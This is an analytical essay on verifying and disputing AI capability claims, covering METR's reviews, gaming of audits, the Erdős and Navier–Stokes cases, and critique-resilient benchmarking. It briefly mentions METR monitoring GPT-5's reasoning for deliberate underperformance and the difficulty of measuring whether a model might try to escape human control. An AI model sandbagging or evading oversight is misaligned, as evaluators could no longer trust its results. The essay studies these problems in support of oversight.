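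A developer's written answers can fill gaps that testing leaves. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. This works only if the reasoning reflects what the model is doing, which depends partly on how the developer trained it. An evaluator cannot find that out from the outputs alone. METR therefore gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist", and the company's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

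The developer's answers are still unverified. But a specific written answer is easier to disprove later than a general assurance, such as OpenAI's earlier statement that METR's findings did not contradict its own results. If a company writes that it never trained a model on an evaluator's tasks, a single training file containing those tasks could disprove it.

Finally, an evaluator can publish its review as it stood before the developer responded. METR published both the original and updated versions of its May review and recommended the original to readers. The original shows that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer and that an outsider had to point this out. Someone who saw only the updated version's ratings would think Anthropic had presented its evidence without serious fault.

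### How a developer could game a review

In October 2025, METR warned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. Its access has improved greatly since then, but some weaknesses remain. During the November assessment, Anthropic could still decline individual requests. Evaluators can report a refusal, but they cannot ask for a document they don't know exists. A dishonest developer could also steer them towards employees with reassuring views, or write an internal memo for them to find.

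The public evidence does not suggest that Anthropic did any of this, and the results embarrassed the company more than they helped it. But using these methods on a company that welcomes scrutiny does little to show whether they would catch a company that doesn't.

An evaluator can make deception harder by comparing kinds of evidence that a developer would struggle to falsify together. If employees say research has barely sped up while internal models' scores rise twice as fast, she has a contradiction to investigate. She can also ask for raw records rather than summaries. METR received only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it could not check whether the questions had been leading.

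METR's finances give it some protection from pressure. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it does not accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses large amounts of free tokens from the companies it evaluates, and it depends on those companies for access, which donors can't provide.

Developers have reasons to be cautious about sharing secrets with evaluators. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents at the organisation in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information.

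Someone with legal power could get more evidence than an invited evaluator. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let legislators demand the unredacted assessment and the data behind it without publishing the details that Anthropic wants to keep from competitors.

### Outside auditors in the United States

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments, and that evaluators should be experts and hold no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic had also engaged SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture.

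Anthropic linked the announcement to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments from September in which companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

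As reported, the commitments set a date for hiring auditors but give them no stated power to contest a capability claim. It is unclear whether an auditor could test an unreleased model, demand the records behind a published figure, or publish a disagreement that the company wanted to suppress. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is more specific about publication, limiting how long a company may withhold findings from tests of a released model.

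An auditor may also have too narrow a task to challenge a claim. If an auditor had checked Anthropic's February survey only for compliance with the company's procedures, it could have confirmed that 16 employees answered and that Anthropic followed up with five of them. But it would have had no reason to raise one of METR's most important criticisms, that "less than 50 per cent" is a poor basis for calling a risk very low.

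In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify, and the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

The objection is weaker for capability claims than for claims about a model's intentions. The claim "AI has not yet doubled the speed of our research" is nearly testable. To test it, an auditor would need the company's data, and the company would need to set the measure of progress, the baseline period and how to treat gains that have other causes. The companies could write those terms, and the auditor's right to publish its answer, into the contracts they are due to sign by the end of December.

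## How disputes are settled

When an outside auditor publicly disagrees with a developer, the developer can publish a reply the next day, and the argument can go on until the model is out of date. Disputes about what a model can do end in five main ways.

| How the dispute ends | What it needs | Who decides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party reruns the test | The same snapshot and settings, on terms both sides accept beforehand | The third party | Whether the test measures the ability |
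| The claimant corrects or withdraws the claim | An error that the claimant can't plausibly deny | The claimant | Whether a weaker claim is true |
| Both sides design a study together | Agreement on which results would count against each side | Both sides, through the rules they wrote | What happens under other conditions |
| Someone produces a certificate that others can check | A task whose result a program or a reader can verify | Anyone who runs the check | Who did the work, and how often the model could repeat it |
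| A new test replaces the old one | People to build it and users willing to switch | The people who use the test | Whether the old claim was true |

Epoch tested a different version of o3 than OpenAI had and didn't know OpenAI's settings, so its test was not a rerun on agreed terms and OpenAI's own figure remained untested.

The two sides in the argument over Apple's puzzles could have run a joint study. They would have had to agree on the puzzle sizes, the tools and the token limit, and to name the results that would change their minds. Instead, each side relied on its own tests. A joint study works only if both sides want an answer, and a developer who benefits from an unclear result may not want one.

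Replacing the test may be so common because it doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how mathematics benchmarks moved from the school problems of GSM8K to competition problems and then to FrontierMath. Models took about three years to pass 90 per cent on GSM8K, but xAI's Grok-3 scored 93.3 per cent on the AIME 2025 competition problems as soon as they came out. Other tests are faulty rather than too easy, as OpenAI decided SWE-bench Pro was. Even then, a repaired version produces new scores without showing which of the old ones were deserved.

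### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff made a claim about the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed, many of which remain unsolved, and withdrew it within days. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, runs a website that records which of the problems are open.

eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how the claim grew. The mathematician Mark Sellke credited GPT-5 with ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and with significant partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Other OpenAI researchers repeated this, according to The Decoder.

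Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his website, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a paper that solves the problem, and GPT-5 had found such papers. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the post then came down and that the staff who had amplified it apologised.

Sellke's and Weil's phrases differ by only a few words, but only Sellke's was accurate. Bloom didn't need access to GPT-5 or a rerun to show this. An earlier paper containing the solution disproves the claim that the problem was unsolved, and any mathematician can check that paper.

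The papers removed the evidence that GPT-5 had solved an open problem, but they did not show that it was unable to solve one. The weaker claim, that GPT-5 was good at finding forgotten results, still held, and Bloom himself called its literature searching useful and impressive. Deleting the post was a poor way to correct it, because people who had seen it might never learn that it was wrong. A correction in the same place, stating what GPT-5 had done, would have been better.

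### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Less than a year later, AI did solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million to anyone who could show whether their solutions always stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reported that they do not always stay smooth. A fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in finite time while its total energy stays finite.

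OpenAI published the proof in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a language for writing proofs as computer code. A program checks that each step follows from the ones before. Readers therefore don't need to trust OpenAI or its agents, or to rerun the model.

A correct result is not evidence of ability if the model copied it. In the Erdős case, the solutions may well have been right, but other people had found them. In the Navier–Stokes case, Lean's check establishes that the theorem is proved, and a wrong proof can't pass by luck, but the check doesn't show where the ideas came from.

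Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out that people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean means the same as the intended problem. The Clay Institute's official description contains four statements, A to D, and proving any of them resolves the problem. OpenAI resolved it by proving C and D, which allow an outside force. Someone who reads only that "Navier–Stokes can blow up" may wrongly think that OpenAI's proof also covers a fluid with no outside force. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved that case in November with a great deal of help from AI, and their proof also has a Lean version.

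Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argues that the AI system that translated OpenAI's written proof into Lean did not do so faithfully, so the two versions do not correspond. If Hansen is right, this undercuts the written proof but does not rebut the theorem, which the Lean version still proves by itself. The written proof would need a separate review, because the Lean check would give readers no reason to trust it.

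Hansen also argues that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is even harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop), which no computer can solve in general. This limit applies to translating all possible texts, so it doesn't prevent a mathematician from comparing one theorem in Lean with the problem it is supposed to solve.

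Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proof can solve the problem of evaluating AI. They argue that if an AI system writes a formal proof too long for people to read, people have to trust the system they were trying to evaluate. This is not quite right for proofs in Lean, because Lean's checker verifies every step regardless of who wrote it. Readers have to trust the checker and understand the statement and its definitions, which can be far shorter than the proof. But Marro and colleagues are right that many tasks cannot be stated formally, and that a formal statement may be wrong.

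A proof can also be correct without teaching anyone much. Brumfiel (2026), in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, reported two weeks after OpenAI's announcement that mathematicians were learning little from its solution. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three later AI-assisted proofs by how well people have "digested" them:

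- A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, is readable.
- Alpöge and Buckmaster's Navier–Stokes proof has a clear general strategy but still needs a proper write-up.
- Alpöge's proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which an internal AI model generated, is enormous and exists only in Lean.

Anyone who claims that AI has advanced human understanding of these problems needs more evidence than the certificates.

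### How much people contributed, and who gets the credit

OpenAI's account describes about 10,000 agents working at once and finding the Navier–Stokes proof in 88 hours. People made several decisions along the way:

1. On 1 September, OpenAI heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and decided to try its new model on all those still open.
2. Staff gave different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem to separate groups of agents. Some tried to prove that solutions stay smooth, and others that they can break down.
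3. They also set easier problems, including one about the Euler equations. Nearly 100 agents solved that one in about 50 hours.
4. Staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group, and passed these on to the others.

TechSpot quotes OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts comparing the last step to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups". The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author but acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

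The result is no less impressive as a demonstration of what AI can do, but it supports the claim that a system of agents steered by people solved the problem, not the stronger claim that a model solved it from its statement alone. To test the stronger claim, an evaluator would need the prompts and logs, or a new run without the steering. The model is not public, and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars, so only OpenAI could arrange such a run.

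The success also doesn't show how often the system would solve problems this hard, because OpenAI started on all the open Millennium problems and then moved its effort to the one that looked most promising.

Credit is a separate dispute. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy both AI-assisted teams used, which combines an infinite series of well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. The missing step was to do this with a smooth force. Buckmaster and Alpöge had done this for the Euler equations by August, and OpenAI accepts that they were first.

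Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's products in their work, which raised the question of whether their ideas had reached OpenAI's model. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company said that "de-identified data" from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it could not rule this out. Smithsonian magazine also reported a stronger assurance, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way.

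The two statements are compatible because the stronger one covers only two months and one product. Those months include August, when the pair had a Lean-checked proof for Euler, but exclude the time of their earlier work. Outsiders can't check either statement without OpenAI's training records. *No. 025* (Torres, 2026) quotes the mathematician Olga Holtz as saying that Lean verification "cannot, by itself, settle scientific credit" or show that the process of discovery was fair.

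### When nobody can write the answer key

Most tasks have no equivalent of Lean. Evaluators usually need an answer key to mark long written answers to hard questions, and Marro and colleagues expect that people will eventually be unable to write such keys. They call this the "post-comprehension regime", in which people can no longer reliably write questions that are hard enough, check the answers, or tell a hard question from a badly worded one.

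The proposed method, critique-resilient benchmarking, relies on the fact that finding one error is often easier than confirming that everything is right. A mathematician who can't vouch for a 50-page proof may still be able to judge whether line 12 follows from line 11. AI models write the questions, answer them and look for errors in one another's answers. People step in only to settle disagreements about specific errors.

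A critique consists of a claim, *c*, that something is wrong, and a witness, *w*, that lets a verifier check the claim. The verifier, *V*, may be a person or a panel, and has a limited budget, *B*, of time or effort. It examines the witness against the question, *q*, and the answer, *a*, and returns one of three verdicts: upheld, rejected or unresolved. The critique is valid if

Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD

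The definition assumes the verifier never upholds a bad witness. Real verifiers sometimes do, so a critique can count as valid and still be mistaken.

A critic can make three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Example of a witness | Result if the verifier upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is incorrect | A counterexample, or a step that doesn't follow | The answer fails |
| The question is ill-posed | Two reasonable readings that lead to different answers | The question is thrown out |
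| The answer is obscure | A major step that the answer asserts without justification | The answer fails |

An answer counts as correct, or "critique-resilient", if no critic makes a valid claim that it is incorrect or obscure. The obscurity rule stops a model from winning with an answer that nobody can follow.

The definition of a valid critique also fits some challenges to capability claims. A wrong patch that passes a coding test shows that the test is flawed, and a verified success disproves the claim that a model cannot do a task. The definition fits poorly when an evaluator wants to show that a model lacks an ability, because a single failure doesn't prove that. The evaluator would have to submit the whole experiment, and the verifier would need a large enough budget to judge the harness, the elicitation and the number of attempts.

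### From a question to a verdict

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight models and 44 areas of mathematics. Each model wrote and answered one question per area. The other seven models then looked for faults in the question and the answer, and one upheld critique was enough to reject the question. This prevents a model from winning by asking something impossible. A model had up to five attempts to write an acceptable question.

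Each of the other models then answered the questions that survived. The model that wrote a question could accept or criticise each answer. If it criticised an answer, the two models could debate the point for up to five turns each. The six remaining models then acted as judges. If they all agreed, their verdict stood. Otherwise, the dispute went to people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science.

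One question concerned an operator that stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular directions by factors λ₁, λ₂, λ₃ and so on. (In technical terms, it is a compact, self-adjoint operator on a Hilbert space.) The question had three parts:

1. Prove that the factors approach zero.
2. Say when the sum of their squares is finite.
3. Explain why that matters.

The answer was right on the first two parts. In the third, it gave the formula

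√(|λ₁|² + |λ₂|² + |λ₃|² + …)

and called it the "trace norm", a measure of the operator's size. The critic objected that this is the Hilbert–Schmidt norm, and that the trace norm is |λ₁| + |λ₂| + |λ₃| + … instead. A simple example shows that the difference matters. If the factors are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the Hilbert–Schmidt norm is about 1.28, but the trace norm is infinite. The critic also pointed out that the answer stated a fact about integral operators too generally.

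In the debate, the model that had written the answer admitted both mistakes, and five of the six judges upheld the critique. GPT-3.5 voted against it on the grounds that the answerer had dealt with the errors by conceding them. This misapplied the rules, under which a concession confirms the critique, but one dissenting vote was enough to send the case to a person, who had to judge only the disputed points. If the critique stands, the answerer loses the round even though it got the first two parts right.

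### Turning verdicts into a ranking

The method estimates the strength of each model and the difficulty of each question from who won. It assumes that

Pr(success) = σ(β − θ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Here β is the answering model's strength and θ is the question's difficulty. NIST's researchers used the same formula, written in a different form, to separate ability from difficulty on ordinary benchmarks.

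Because models write the questions, Marro and colleagues split the difficulty into two parts:

θ = α + δ

The first part, α, measures how hard the author's questions usually are for other models, and δ measures how much harder or easier this particular question is. Each model therefore gets one score for answering and another for setting questions and catching errors. The two scores are related, but Llama 4 Maverick, for example, ranked notably higher at answering than at setting questions.

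### Results for eight models

Of the 352 question slots, 271 ended with an acceptable question. These questions led to 1,897 rounds between an author and an answerer. The answerer won 1,226 and the author won 671. Authors criticised 618 answers. The judges unanimously upheld 566 of these critiques and rejected ten, which left about 40 for people to decide.

To check the results, Marro and colleagues used a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as a substitute for an answer key.

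| Model | Acceptable questions, out of 44 | Answers GPT-5.4 judged correct | Critiques GPT-5.4 agreed with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 44 | 98.9% | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 97.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 96.7% | 94.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35 | 44.5% | 91.9% |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 39.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 31.5% | 92.4% |
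| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8 | 15.7% | 95.3% |

The method's ranking put the first four models in a leading group, followed by Llama 4 Maverick, Phi-4 and GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 last. The ranking agreed well with results on three mathematics competitions, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order. Scores from part of the data predicted the winner of 92 per cent of unseen rounds, compared with 65 per cent for always guessing the more common result.

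This is good evidence that the scores reflect mathematical ability, but almost any mathematics test would separate GPT-5.2 from GPT-3.5. The method is meant for comparing the strongest models, and the four strongest here had similar scores.

Marro and colleagues also found that the rankings hardly changed when models, even GPT-3.5, replaced people as the final adjudicators. They take this as a sign that a weak verifier can judge disputes between stronger systems. But people had decided only about 2 per cent of the rounds, so replacing them could not have changed the rankings much. A better test would use many disputes that are hard to judge.

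### Answers that survive because the critics are weak

An answer can count as correct because it is right or because the critics missed its errors. In the main stage, only the question's author checks each answer, so if an author misses the errors in a fifth of flawed answers, those answers will pass. If seven critics each missed a fifth of errors and their mistakes were independent, they would all miss the same error only about once in 78,000 cases. But models often make the same mistakes, so this would happen much more often.

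The high agreement rates in the table don't remove this worry. Marro and colleagues also publish a second accuracy measure, and the two sets of figures are consistent only if nearly all the agreements were on the same verdict, presumably that an answer was wrong. If so, the agreement rates show that the errors critics reported were usually real, but not how many errors the critics missed.

Contradictions between surviving answers are more informative, because at least one of the two answers must be wrong. GPT-5.4 found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, or about 4 per cent. The rate was between 14 and 19 per cent for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, and at most 0.4 per cent for pairs from the four strongest models. Some wrong answers therefore survived, mostly from weak models. But this check can't detect an error that two models share, because their answers would agree.

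The ranking has the same weakness. An answer may survive because the question was easy or because the critic missed a mistake, and the formula can't separate the two cases. The method therefore gives each author a single score for both setting questions and catching errors.

Stronger critics may find errors that earlier ones missed, so evaluators can run the same questions again with them, without a new answer key. Evaluators should therefore report which critics they used and when. They also shouldn't report "no error found by these eight models" as "correct", which is a stronger claim.

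### A conference track for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, argue that machine learning lacks a proper place to publish critiques of existing papers. Journals can correct or retract a paper, but the large conferences where most AI research appears generally cannot force authors to withdraw anything. Critics turn to blogs and social media, where a large following can matter more than a good argument. Even a critique in a respected journal may go unread. One response to a well-known paper on adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) has 2 per cent as many citations as the paper it criticises.

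Under the proposal, conferences such as NeurIPS would review critiques separately from other papers and link each accepted critique to the work it challenges. Reviewers would ask whether a critique is rigorous, addresses something central, helps improve the field and concerns influential work. The original authors could respond and might take part in the review.

The track would cover challenges to the assumptions behind a result as well as failures to reproduce it. For example, several papers had predicted that AI models would quickly degrade as they trained on text from earlier models. Their experiments were sound but rested on the unrealistic assumption that developers would throw away all older data. When later researchers mixed old and new data, the models hardly degraded. Reproducing the original experiments would have confirmed their results without exposing the problem.

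Some claims are too vague to refute. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's complaint about InstaHide, a method for protecting training data. Its creators called it private without defining privacy, so no attack could count as breaking it.

A refutation can also be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples did not work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer and colleagues would rely on strict review and several rounds of exchange to catch such errors. The track could also attract personal attacks and trivial complaints, which the review criteria are meant to keep out.

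Those criteria would also exclude some useful challenges. A single wrong answer key is easy to prove but probably too minor for a conference paper. Conferences also take months to review submissions, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The track would suit disputes about methods and broad conclusions, such as the one over Apple's puzzles, better than disputes about newly announced products.

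### No duty to answer

Without a lawsuit or an official investigation, nobody can make a company reply to a critique of its claims. A conference could only publish the critique. Developers can decline to take part in NIST's programme for testing models on unpublished data. METR's reviews of Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation, and the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire have no stated power to demand an answer. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act, but the Act's rules for the most advanced models concern large-scale risks, not disputed scores.

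Developers respond when a challenge is public, easy to check and embarrassing to ignore, as Bloom's was. A challenger with a witness can publish it with the date she sent it to the developer and any reply she received. If her evidence is an expensive experiment, the developer can more easily dismiss it by saying that she used the wrong settings.

If a developer doesn't answer a challenge, its claim may still be true. But if the challenge undercuts a claim that a model can do something, that claim is unsupported until someone answers. An unanswered challenge matters more when the developer says that its model cannot do something dangerous, because the developer has the burden of proof and may already be relying on the claim to justify a release. The companies now hiring auditors could commit to answering such challenges in writing by a fixed date and let the auditor publish both the challenge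 and the answer.
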